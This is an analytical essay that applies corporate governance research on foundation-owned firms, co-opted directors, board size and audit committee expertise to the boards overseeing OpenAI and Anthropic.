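Charities that recruited directors for their fundraising ability had boards that put more effort into fundraising but did less to monitor programmes and set policy. O'Regan's *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?* reports some evidence from New York City nonprofits that executives use their power to push boards towards fundraising and away from monitoring. Fama and Jensen expected donors on the board to monitor closely because their own money was at stake, but these results suggest that a board full of fundraisers may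 not. An AI company that picks directors for their access to capital could also end up with a board that raises more money and monitors less.

### Companies that foundations own

Self-perpetuating boards also control some large businesses, mostly in northern Europe. Typically a company's founder gives a controlling stake to a foundation, whose directors then choose their own successors. In some cases another body appoints the directors, as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences does for the Carlsberg Foundation. Such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's hundred largest companies, according to *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013).

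Many companies owned by foundations are old and highly successful, which Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) call striking in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*. Standard economic theory predicts that such companies will do badly. The foundations' directors receive fixed fees, averaging a little over $13,000 a year in Denmark, and seldom own any of the company. Nobody can take the company over, and private parties generally can't sue the directors for managing it poorly.

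The Danish companies do last longer than others. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies survive past the age of 40, against 10 percent of the others. Part of that gap exists only because founders often hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, so companies that failed young never became foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared companies that had reached 30, and found that 80 percent of the ordinary ones had gone by the age of 60, against 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones.

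Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less. Equity made up 52 percent of their assets, compared with 42 percent at other companies. Their managers left less often than managers of comparable companies, but after a loss they were more likely to leave than managers of family-owned companies.

However, the foundation-owned companies were no less likely than family-owned ones to close or be sold in a given year. Families also tend to keep a business for a long time, without needing a self-perpetuating board. Some of the stability in the Danish figures probably comes from having a patient owner, whoever picks that owner's directors.

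In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) matched listed foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry, in more than 40 countries from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies' annual return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher, and the stock market valued them more highly.

A founder whose company is failing has little reason to set up a foundation for it, so the foundations may have started with the better companies. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and few founders can see that far ahead. That is a fair point, but such long holding periods also mean that foundation-owned companies that collapsed before 2001 are missing from the data. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation ownership is financially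 competitive, not that it is superior. Several foundations that own companies, including the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations, helped pay for the research.

None of this measures how well a company serves a mission like an AI company's. Keeping the business alive is itself a goal of most Danish foundations, so a company that survives has largely done what its founder wanted. But one of OpenAI's directors argued in 2023 that the company's destruction might serve its mission. Schröder and Thomsen have found in other work that foundation-owned companies do better on environmental and social performance. That comes closer to measuring a mission, but an AI company could treat its staff well and cut its emissions while releasing a dangerous model. Thomsen also writes in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that foundation ownership needs exceptional leadership and robust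 governance.

### Why distance from the company helps

Some foundations oversee their companies much better than others. In their 2013 paper, Hansmann and Thomsen traced part of the difference to managerial distance, their term for how separate the foundation is from the company it owns. With no distance, the same people sit on both boards and announce which body they are acting for. With great distance, the foundation has its own directors, staff and offices.

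They studied 113 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and gave each one a score from zero to six. A company earned a point for each of these features:

- no more than two people sat on both boards;
- the company had outside shareholders;
- its shares traded on a stock exchange;
- the foundation owned other companies too;
- the foundation had a separate address;
- the foundation's charter set a general charitable purpose.

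Each extra point went with about one percentage point more profit on assets, which is a lot when the average was about 5 percent.

Separation between the foundation's board and the company's board mattered most. Companies whose two boards shared no more than two people earned a 6.6 percent return on assets, compared with 3.8 percent for the rest. Some overlap was better than none, perhaps because a foundation with nobody inside the company knows too little about it. Companies did best when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board.

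The greater the distance, the more closely chief executives' departures also followed poor profits. In companies with no distance, poor profits had no significant effect on whether the chief executive left. Hansmann and Thomsen couldn't tell dismissals from retirements, however.

The cause could run the other way, because successful companies might create distance, for example by listing their shares. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this and found that distance in 1998 predicted profits five to ten years later, but 1998 profits did not predict later distance. A more serious weakness is that the effect nearly vanished when they left out companies with outside shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic both have outside shareholders, so they resemble the companies where distance seemed to matter.

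Danish law used to require that, when a foundation owned a converted savings bank, more than half of the foundation's directors also sit on the bank's board. Some of these banks failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' lack of active oversight. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011.

On this evidence, Anthropic's design looks better than OpenAI's, because no trustee sits on the company's board, while OpenAI's two boards have mostly the same members.

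But the Danish result is about profit and may not fully apply to safety. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance works because managers have fewer chances to lobby the foundation's directors, who come to identify with the foundation and are less prone to groupthink. These effects could help a director who cares about safety. They also describe distant directors as "virtual owners", who see the company roughly as an investor would. But a safety board lacks the kind of clear number that investors can watch. Anthropic's trustees can read the company's revenue every quarter, but they may learn about a worrying test result only if somebody tells them. Without good information, distance could therefore make a safety board more commercial.

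### Why Novo Nordisk is a weak comparison

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs, is probably the most impressive company controlled by a foundation, and Schröder and Thomsen use it as their example of what the model can achieve. They found that foundation ownership was associated with an even larger advantage in the life sciences, where customers struggle to judge what they are buying. That fits Hansmann's argument about trust. The comparison with an AI company has some merit, because someone who relies on a chatbot's medical advice is in much the same position as a patient.

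The differences matter more, though. When a Novo Nordisk drug sells well, the Novo Nordisk Foundation can fund more research grants, so it rarely has to choose between profit and its charitable work. Anthropic's trustees may have to ask the company to give up revenue, and people doubt they would be willing to.

The foundation can also rely on medicines regulators to decide, after clinical trials, whether a drug is safe enough to sell. No American regulator has to approve an AI model before its release, which leaves far more to the company's own board.

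Novo Nordisk can pay for much of its growth from its sales. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can do this, because a foundation that wants to keep control will hesitate to bring in outside capital. AI developers are in nearly the opposite position. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend several times as much on computing power as it has in cash.

The Danish model is even less reassuring for listed companies. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies had a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points lower than unlisted ones, and invested much less. They suspect that outside shareholders push for short-term earnings. Anthropic is now listed too, although its founders' voting majority should shield it from some of that pressure.

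Danish foundations also answer to the state, which checks that they obey the law and their charters and can replace their boards in extreme cases. Attorneys general play a similar role for the OpenAI Foundation, but Anthropic's trust has no public supervisor.

Novo Nordisk is also an example picked because it succeeded. A study of self-perpetuating boards begun in 1980 would have had to include foundations whose companies have since shrunk or disappeared.

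### Do boards choose people like themselves?

Stockholders elect the directors of listed companies, but they nearly always approve the candidates the company proposes, so the boards of many ordinary companies come close to choosing their own successors, often with the chief executive's help. Research on how these boards choose directors is therefore relevant to self-perpetuating boards.

In *Who Shall Govern?*, Westphal and Zajac (1995) followed 413 large American companies from 1986 to 1991. New directors tended to resemble the chief executive demographically when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and to resemble the existing board when the board was more powerful. Chief executives who were more similar to their boards tended to get more generous pay contracts.

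Strong boards chose new directors who resembled the existing members rather than the CEO. For a self-perpetuating board, this might even be an advantage. If the first members really care about the mission, people like them may care about it too, and the board could hold its values for decades. But Westphal and Zajac measured demographic similarity, and two economists of the same age from the same university can disagree completely about the dangers of AI, so a board could keep choosing demographically similar members and still lose its commitment to the mission.

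Anthropic's trust hasn't clearly followed the pattern of members choosing people like themselves, since its newer members come from different fields than the AI specialists who left. Its mix of expertise seems to be drifting instead, and because the trustees consult the chief executive on appointments, the change may reflect his preferences as well as theirs.

### Co-opted directors

A co-opted director is one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) suspected that such directors feel some loyalty to the chief executive, who usually has a say in their appointment. In their sample of large, medium and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010, co-opted directors held an average of 47 percent of board seats.

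An increase of one standard deviation in the co-opted share of a board weakened the link between poor performance and the chief executive's dismissal by about two-thirds. Chief executives with co-opted boards also earned more, though their pay didn't depend more on performance, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment. The share of independent directors, the usual measure of a board's quality, explained very little. Independent directors watched the chief executive more closely if they had joined before the chief executive did.

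Long-serving chief executives accumulate co-opted directors, so the result might only reflect their time in the job. Coles and colleagues found similar results after removing the effect of tenure. They also used new stock exchange rules from 2002 that forced some companies to appoint more independent directors. These directors counted as co-opted because they arrived after the chief executive, but the rules had created the need for them. The results were largely the same.

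The main weakness is how the study measures dismissal. Companies often describe a firing as a retirement, so Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before 60 as forced out. This measure would include a 58-year-old who left to teach and miss a 63-year-old whom the board pushed out.

Protecting managers from dismissal can also have benefits. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports that companies with more co-opted directors produce more innovation, apparently because managers can take risks without fearing for their jobs. At an AI company, a secure chief executive could delay a profitable model without worrying about the share price, but could also release a risky one without fear of the board.

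### How co-opted are OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards?

The co-opted share is the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, and Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding in 2021. In the table below, each man counts towards the size of his board but not as a co-opted director. Founder-directors who joined before the chief executive took office, or at the same time, are neither co-opted nor independent, so they too count only towards board size. The 2026 figures for OpenAI assume that the directors who served after the 2025 restructuring are still on the board.

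| Board | Directors | Co-opted | Co-opted share | Share who are independent and joined before the chief executive took office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit, before Altman's dismissal in November 2023 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| OpenAI Group PBC, late 2026 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI Foundation, late 2026 | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average company studied by Coles and colleagues | | | 0.47 | 0.35 |

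OpenAI's board has changed sharply since it dismissed Altman. Only one director on that board, Helen Toner, had joined after he became chief executive. Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley had joined in 2018, and the other two were co-founders. D'Angelo is now the only director left from before 2019. If OpenAI behaves like the companies in the American study, its present directors would be much slower to dismiss Altman over poor results. That worry is reasonable, but one dismissal can't show that the board acted because so few of its directors had joined under Altman.

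Anthropic's figure is harder to interpret. The trust chose three of the four co-opted directors and investors elected the fourth, so counting all four as Amodei's allies makes little sense. But counting none of them ignores the advice he gives the trustees. His sister Daniela, a co-founder, probably also cares whether he keeps his job. The share could be anything from zero to 0.83, depending on how one counts these people.

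The measure also gives odd results at a company still run by its founder. No independent director can have joined before the founder, so the last column will be zero however good the directors are. All of Anthropic's trustees would likewise count as co-opted, because the trust did not exist when Amodei became CEO.

The co-opted share is based on when directors joined and doesn't measure their loyalty. If OpenAI's directors replaced Altman tomorrow, their co-opted share would fall to zero, though nearly all the same people would still be on the board. The measure also comes from research on dismissals for poor financial results. A chief executive who made a fortune by releasing unsafe models would not count as a poor performer in that research, and even a board with no co-opted directors might not dismiss him. The figures do show that few directors at either company joined before the current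 chief executive took office. The companies therefore depend heavily on the bodies that appoint their directors, and at OpenAI few members of that body joined before Altman took office either.

### Telling a faithful board from an entrenched one

A board that preserves its mission and a board that protects its members usually look the same. Both last for decades, choose familiar successors and seldom remove anyone. Survival and profit don't show which kind a board is, so the Danish studies leave the question open. The difference appears only when keeping to the mission requires a sacrifice, such as a director's friendship or seat, or a large sum of money for the organisation.

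A better study could take several hundred charities with clear written purposes and ask independent readers to judge whether each one still served its purpose 20 years later, without telling them how its board filled its seats. If self-perpetuating boards preserve missions, their charities should have strayed less than those whose members elect the board, particularly where straying would have brought in money. If such boards keep a group in power, they should re-elect directors who rarely attend and lose the ones who disagree.

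Founders choose how a board will fill its seats, so careful founders might explain both the kind of board a charity has and its faithfulness to its mission. The strongest test would use a change that the organisations did not choose, as Coles and colleagues did with the 2002 stock exchange rules. For example, if a state required existing charities above a certain size to add elected directors, researchers could compare charities just above the threshold with those just below it.

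OpenAI and Anthropic are only two companies, so no statistical study will settle whether it matters who sits on their boards. Outsiders could still learn a lot from the companies' records, especially those showing which warnings reached the directors, what the directors did about them, whether the warnings proved right, and whether members who had argued for caution kept their seats. The companies could publish these records after two or three years, when the commercial secrets in them no longer mattered. Anthropic's annual trustee elections make it unusually easy to check whether cautious members kept their seats. If a trustee opposed Amodei over a release and the other trustees re-elected her the following year, that would be better evidence of independence than the trust surviving another decade.

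## How many directors should there be?

Anthropic's trust has five seats, Anthropic's board has seven, and the OpenAI Foundation's board has eleven members. Economists have studied board size since the 1990s, mostly by comparing it with profits or share prices, and they still disagree about whether large boards do harm.

A larger board has more expertise to draw on. On a board of five, one person might understand cybersecurity and another finance, while a board of eleven could also include a biologist, an AI researcher and a former regulator. Extra directors also bring contacts and can share the committee work.

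But additional directors also slow the board down. In a two-hour meeting, five directors could each speak for 24 minutes, while eleven could each speak for about 11. A director who knows that ten colleagues have received the same 200-page safety evaluation may skim it and trust somebody else to read it properly, which economists call free-riding. Good directors are also scarce, so the eleventh person a board recruits may be less able, or busier, than the fifth.

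### Do companies with small boards do better?

The best-known evidence for small boards is Yermack's *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (1996). He studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991 and found that those with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. This held after he accounted for company size, industry and growth opportunities. In an earlier version covering 792 companies, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors* (1994), value fell as boards grew from four directors to ten and then levelled off.

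Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998), in *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms*, found the same pattern in 879 Finnish companies, most of them much smaller. The median company had three directors and assets of about $800,000. Profitability fell as boards grew from two members to six.

The Finnish result casts some doubt on the explanation suggested by the economist Michael Jensen, that people discuss a chief executive's failings less frankly in a large group, which leaves the chief executive in control. In a small company the manager is usually also an owner, so the board has less conflict between managers and owners to police. Eisenberg and his co-authors therefore suspected that people have trouble communicating and coordinating even in groups of four or five.

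They also suggested that, because banks finance many small Finnish companies, the fourth or fifth director may be a bank officer who dislikes risky projects. Profits would then fall because of who joined the board rather than its size. This matters for AI companies because a director who talks managers out of profitable risks would count as a failure in a study of profits, but might be doing what a safety board is meant to do.

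Complicated companies may need larger boards. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) found in *Boards* that Tobin's Q rose with board size at complex companies, because of the outside directors, and fell with it at simple ones. They also found some evidence that companies spending heavily on research were worth more when insiders held a larger share of the seats. An AI developer is both complex and research-heavy, so the study gives it reason to add both outsiders who can advise and insiders who understand the research, though insiders are poor overseers of their own work.

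Tim Loughran, Bill McDonald and Jun Yang have since tried to separate different kinds of complexity. In *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), they describe counting 53 words such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives" in more than 75,000 annual reports from American companies between 1995 and 2022. Companies with complex international operations or many divisions tended to have larger boards, while those with complex finances or legal troubles had smaller ones. Larger boards were associated with higher company value where the complexity came from accounting, hedging or organisational structure, and with lower value where it came from finance. Loughran and his co-authors suggest that specialised, confidential matters suit a small group that monitors closely. Deciding whether a model is safe to release is also specialised and confidential, but no one has tested whether the finding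 carries over.

Studies disagree on whether larger boards are associated with better or worse performance on average. *Number of Directors and Financial Performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1999) pooled 131 samples and found that companies with larger boards tended to perform better.

### When the law makes a board grow

All of these studies compare companies that mostly chose their own board size. A company in trouble might add directors in the hope of better advice, and a researcher looking a year later would find a large board and poor profits, even though the board had not caused them. To find out whether size itself matters, researchers need a change that the companies did not choose, like the 2002 stock exchange rules in the research on co-opted directors.

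German law makes it possible to compare similar companies that face different minimum board sizes. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. Since 1976, the supervisory board has needed at least 12 members at companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees in Germany, 16 at companies with up to 20,000, and 20 above that. A company with 10,100 German employees is probably much like one with 9,900, but its supervisory board must have at least 16 members instead of 12.

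Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023), in *Does Board Size Matter?*, compared German companies on either side of the 10,000-employee threshold between 1987 and 2016. Above it, the median board had 16 members instead of 12, and annual return on assets was 2 to 3 percentage points lower. Tobin's Q was lower by about 0.2, against an average of 1.35. Employees elect half of the supervisory board on both sides of the threshold, so their share of the seats cannot explain the difference.

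Jenter and his co-authors checked the result in several ways. They found no similar drops at other points, such as 8,000 or 12,000 employees, where the law required no change. They also found no sign that companies were keeping their workforce just below 10,000 to avoid the extra directors. Finally, they went back to the 1970s and compared 38 companies that the new law forced to have boards of at least 16 with 38 that needed only 12. The first group's return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points relative to the second.

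The extra directors did not seem to make the boards softer on managers, since chief executives left about as often and earned about as much above the line as below it. Companies with the larger boards had lower profit margins, and investors reacted worse to their acquisitions. The drop in margins was at least as large among companies that had not crossed the line in the previous three years, so the cost of settling in new members does not fully explain it.

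The main weakness is the small sample. Only 67 companies had between 7,500 and 12,500 German employees, and the estimates vary a good deal. The study also concerns growth from 12 members to 16, which is weak evidence on whether a body of five should grow to seven.

By contrast, Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, found no significant link between board size and performance among about 6,000 American companies between 1991 and 2003 once they accounted for past performance. Past performance affects who sits on a board, because a chief executive who has had several good years can bargain for friendlier directors and a company that has grown may want different ones. When they ignored it, they found the usual link between large boards and poor performance. When they added it to the same calculation, the estimated effect of board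 size shrank by more than 90 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The result was also insignificant under a fuller method that allowed for lasting differences between companies.

That method uses each company's history as a substitute for an experiment, and it can mislead if something unmeasured changes both the board and the profits. Wintoki and his co-authors say that natural experiments are still better evidence when researchers can find them. The German law is an example of a natural experiment.

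The two studies may both be right. If companies usually pick a board size that suits them, boards of 8 and 12 will do about equally well on average. A law that pushes a company from 12 directors to 16 takes away that choice. Some proposals would give workers, neighbours of data centres or public officials their own seats on AI companies' boards. Adding those seats to the existing ones would force boards to grow, and the German evidence suggests that this could cost the companies money. Losing two or three percentage points of return might still be worthwhile if larger boards made better safety decisions, but the study provides no evidence on whether they do.

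### Nonprofits give seats to people who bring something

Large boards look better in research on nonprofits. *Nonprofit boards* (Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda, 2012) found that nonprofits running more programmes had larger boards, and that larger boards were associated with better overall performance but a weaker link between managers' pay and results.

*Nonprofit Boards* (2011), a summary published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, treats a board seat as a kind of trade. A donor offers a museum $5 million and wants it to open a children's wing. The museum gives her a seat if the money is worth more than the cost of accommodating the wing. After several such trades, the museum has a large board, plenty of money and many aims. Its chief executive finds it hard to know which aim to put first, so the board can't easily tie the executive's pay to one result. An earlier version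 of the study, *Access, Board Size and Incentives in Nonprofit Firms*, likewise found that larger boards were better at raising funds and gave managers weaker incentives.

Performance here means raising and spending money, so the result is weak evidence of whether the museum kept to its purpose. If anything, the trade-off is a warning for the OpenAI Foundation, because each director who joins for what they can contribute may also have an aim that competes with safety.

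There is little other evidence on how board size affects an organization's pursuit of its purpose. Nonprofit Quarterly, reviewing Ostrower's national surveys of charities, reports that board size apparently did not matter. *Board-level governance and corporate social responsibility* (Hussain, 2023) combined 89 studies and found that board size and the presence of a dedicated committee were the closest predictors of companies' performance on social responsibility. But companies that already cared about social responsibility may have been more likely to have large boards and dedicated committees.

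### What extra votes add

Extra members can help a board, but the benefit depends on who they are. Suppose each member has a 60 percent chance of judging correctly whether a model is safe to release, and the members judge independently.

With three members, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The probability that a particular pair is right and the third member is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144. There are three possible pairs, so exactly two members are right with probability 0.432. The total is 0.648, so the board is right about 65 percent of the time.

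If each of five members independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four, so the probability is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or about 68 percent. The same method gives 71 percent for seven members and 75 percent for eleven.

Now suppose that half the time all eleven members share one judgement, perhaps because they trained in the same field or heard the same briefing from management. In those cases the board is no more accurate than a single member, who is right 60 percent of the time. When the members judge independently, the board is right 75 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 68 percent.

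| Members | Votes needed | Majority is right, independent judgements | Majority is right, one shared judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 65% | 62% |
| 5 | 3 | 68% | 64% |
| 7 | 4 | 71% | 66% |
| 11 | 6 | 75% | 68% |

Eleven people who think alike half the time do about as well as five who think independently. A board that recruits people like its existing members can therefore double in size and gain very little. This is a particular danger when members choose their own successors.

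Better members help more than extra ones. Three independent members who are each right 70 percent of the time produce a correct majority 78 percent of the time, which is more often than eleven members who are each right 60 percent of the time. Extra members can also make decisions worse. If managers' briefings were so misleading that each member was right only 40 percent of the time, a board of eleven would be right 25 percent of the time, less often than a single member deciding alone.

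The calculation leaves out the discussion directors have before they vote. One member who understands a test result may persuade the other ten, and then the board does better than the table suggests, but a confident member who misreads the result can also persuade them.

### What an empty seat does

All three bodies have an odd number of seats, so they cannot tie if everyone votes, but a single vacancy makes a tie possible. A tied proposal usually fails, so whatever was already going to happen goes ahead.

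The next table uses the same assumptions, with independent members who are each right 60 percent of the time. It also assumes that each body decides by simple majority and that nobody has a casting vote.

| Body | Members voting | Chance that a good proposal passes | Chance that a bad proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, full | 5 | 68% | 32% |
| With one vacancy | 4 | 48% | 18% |
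| Anthropic's board, full | 7 | 71% | 29% |
| With one vacancy | 6 | 54% | 18% |
| OpenAI Foundation's board, full | 11 | 75% | 25% |
| With one vacancy | 10 | 63% | 17% |

An empty seat makes a board less likely to do anything, good or bad. Whether this is safer depends on what happens when the board does nothing. If managers have already decided to release a model and the directors must vote to stop them, a vacancy makes the release more likely. On a seven-member board, one vacancy cuts the chance of stopping a dangerous model from 71 percent to 54 percent.

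The vacancy on Anthropic's board gave Dario Amodei more power, if loops is right about his tie-breaking vote. With all seven seats filled, he would need three other directors to carry a proposal, but with six he needed only two. The trust has a majority of only four to three, which it would lose if one of its directors resigned, or for a single vote if one missed a meeting or recused himself.

The trust is small enough for departures to matter a great deal. Just before Christopher Stubbs joined in October, it had three trustees, so two people could have formed a majority of the body that fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. With four trustees, a two-two split over a candidate could leave the trust's fifth seat empty indefinitely, because no outsider can break the tie. A deadline for filling vacancies, with a named outsider to choose if the trustees miss it, would solve this,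 but it would also give someone else a say.

Losing one director matters less to the OpenAI Foundation. Its problem is closer to the one about shared judgement, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, where they hear the same presentations from the same managers. If those nine always voted together, the other two could never change a result, and the board would be right 60 percent of the time, the same as a single director. The Safety and Security Committee partly avoids this, because a few members of a large board can halt a release without persuading the rest. The committee is also small enough for everyone to speak, but its advantage depends on its members judging the evidence for themselves.

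## What research on financial experts shows

Good judgement helps a board more than extra seats do, but nobody can measure a candidate's judgement in advance. A board can look for relevant knowledge instead, and the best evidence on whether that works comes from finance. Since 2003, American public companies have had to disclose whether their audit committee includes a qualified financial expert. Researchers have studied how these directors affect false accounting, borrowing, takeovers and bank losses.

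### How US law came to ask for an expert

Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts and inflated its profits, collapsed in December 2001. An accounting professor chaired its audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts and outside auditor. After further scandals at Tyco and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

Section 407 of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of audit committee financial expert*, requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee includes at least one financial expert and, if not, why not. A company need not have an expert, but few would want to tell investors that their committee has none, so in practice the rule works much like a requirement.

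Congress left the definition of a financial expert to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. In October 2002 the SEC (2002) published a draft that would also have made companies disclose how many experts they had and who they were. The draft definition was narrow, requiring experience of preparing or auditing financial statements, usually as an accountant, auditor or senior finance officer at a company that filed reports with the SEC.

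That definition drew more comments than anything else in the draft, and most of them called it too strict. Small companies doubted that they could find anyone who qualified. Some commenters pointed out that an audit committee oversees the accounts and does not prepare them. Others feared that in specialised industries such as insurance, nearly everyone with the right experience would have ties to a competitor. In January 2003 the SEC (2003) issued a final rule with a broader definition, though an expert must still meet all five parts of it.

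| What the expert must know | Draft, October 2002 | Final rule, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting principles and financial statements | Understanding | Understanding |
| Estimates, accruals and reserves | Experience of applying the principles to items like the company's own | Ability to assess how the principles apply in general |
| Work with financial statements | Experience of preparing or auditing statements that raise similar issues | Experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating statements of similar complexity, or of actively supervising people who do |
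| Internal controls over financial reporting | Experience | Understanding |
| What an audit committee does | Understanding | Understanding |

Estimates and reserves involve some of the hardest judgements in accounting. A company that sells $500 million of washing machines must estimate how much it will spend on warranty repairs. If it cuts the amount it sets aside from 4 percent of sales to 2 percent, its reported profit rises by $10 million with no extra sales. An expert on the audit committee should know to ask why the percentage fell.

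The final rule lists four ways to acquire this knowledge, and one is enough:

- training and experience as a finance chief, chief accountant, controller, public accountant or auditor, or in a similar job;
- active supervision of someone in one of those jobs;
- experience of overseeing or assessing how companies or accountants prepare, audit or evaluate financial statements, for example at a regulator;
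- other relevant experience, which the company must briefly describe.

The SEC's wider definition let in investment bankers, venture capitalists and financial analysts. The SEC reasoned that they often examine accounts with "a healthy dose of skepticism" and would be ready to question managers. A chief executive can also qualify, but only by having taken a real part in the financial work, not just by supervising the finance chief.

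The SEC refused to let committee members qualify jointly as a financial expert, because Congress had written "at least one member". Some commenters had argued that a former auditor who understood the accounts and a banker who understood the controls should together count as one expert. A company that has only such a combination has to say that it has no expert, but it may explain which members meet which parts of the definition.

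Commenters also feared that naming the expert would invite lawsuits and put good candidates off. The SEC still required companies to name at least one expert, but it added a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from some liability. The named director does not count as an "expert" under the securities law that holds certain specialists responsible for errors in documents used to sell shares. Being named also does not add to the director's duties or reduce those of the other members, who cannot leave the accounts to their colleague.

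### Do experts prevent false accounts?

A company that discovers it has published the wrong profits has to publish corrected ones, which is called a restatement. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003) compared each of 159 American companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with a company of similar size in the same industry that had not. Of the restating companies, 18 percent had an independent director with a background in accounting or finance, compared with 44 percent of the others. Such a director sat on the audit committee at 15 percent of the restating companies and 33 percent of the others.

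The difference remained large after Agrawal and Chadha accounted for company size and past profits. Suppose that one of two otherwise identical companies has restated its earnings, and only one of the two had a financial expert on its board. Their estimate implies about a 20 percent chance that the company with the expert was the one that restated, compared with 50 percent if having an expert made no difference.

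Board independence and audit committee independence made no detectable difference. The share of the auditor's fees that came from consulting also made none, although Congress had restricted such work because it might make auditors reluctant to challenge a client.

Careful companies may be more likely to recruit accountants. Agrawal and Chadha replied that better-managed companies would be expected to have been more profitable in earlier years, and companies with experts had not been. That is only a partial answer, because a profitable company can still be careless with its accounts. They also considered whether experts might help companies avoid restatements by hiding errors, but thought it unlikely because independent directors have little to gain from a cover-up and much to lose.

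Agrawal and Chadha counted people as financial experts if they had an accounting or financial analyst's qualification or had managed a company's finances. They did not count chief executives who had only supervised the finance chief, so their result is better evidence for a rule like the SEC's narrow draft than for its final rule.

Investors also seemed to prefer the narrow definition of a financial expert. Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before the Act took effect. Share prices rose in the three days around the announcement when the new member was an accounting expert, but did not react to other kinds of financial expert. These price changes reflect only investors' expectations of what the directors would achieve, which may have been wrong.

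The rise came mainly at companies that were already well governed. Defond and colleagues suggest that strong governance helps a company use an accountant's knowledge well. But Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2006), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management*, studied the accounts themselves and found that experts reduced earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother, at companies whose other governance was weak. Both findings could be right if experts have the most to correct where other checks are weak, but investors doubt that a badly run company will listen to them.

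### Experts whom managers can ignore

The new rule seemed to change audit committees within a year. According to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005), 21 percent of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, identified a financial expert in 2003, and 91 percent did a year later. The number of named experts rose from 146 to 832.

Much of that change was in labels, because companies could give the title to directors they already had. Badolato, Donelson and Ege instead used directors' biographies to identify who had financial expertise, whatever the company called them. By that measure, the average audit committee had 1.9 experts in 2001 and 2.2 in 2008, an increase of about one expert for every three committees.

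*Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) mainly examines what companies gave up to get accounting experts on their audit committees. Retired auditors tend to have less prestige in business than former chief executives, and as accountants joined, audit committees lost standing relative to the managers they oversaw. The paper measured standing by combining seats on other listed companies' boards, seats on private companies' boards, and degrees from elite universities. A committee had high standing if it exceeded the chief executive and finance chief by more than the typical margin on all three.

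Across about 29,000 company-years between 2001 and 2008, financial expertise alone had no significant link with accounting irregularities, meaning cases in which regulators or investors alleged deliberate misreporting. Committees that combined expertise with high standing were significantly less likely to have an irregularity in a given year, by about half a percentage point. That is a substantial reduction, given an average risk of 2.8 percent.

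However, that estimate seems to describe a committee made up entirely of experts. Taken at face value, the same figures imply that high standing was associated with slightly more irregularities when fewer than about four-fifths of the members were experts. On the average committee, little more than half were experts. These are rough averages from a complicated model, but they don't support choosing eminent people who do not know the subject.

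Badolato and colleagues found no similar effect on honest accounting mistakes. This fits their explanation that a respected, knowledgeable committee works mainly by deterrence. Managers planning to mislead investors may reconsider if they expect the committee to understand the deception and refuse to back down, but honest mistakes can't be deterred. One audit committee chair had told earlier researchers that detecting fraud was "totally beyond the competency of any audit committee member". But the finance director of a British company described the deterrent effect, saying of its audit committee that "no one would dream of pulling a fast one on any of them".

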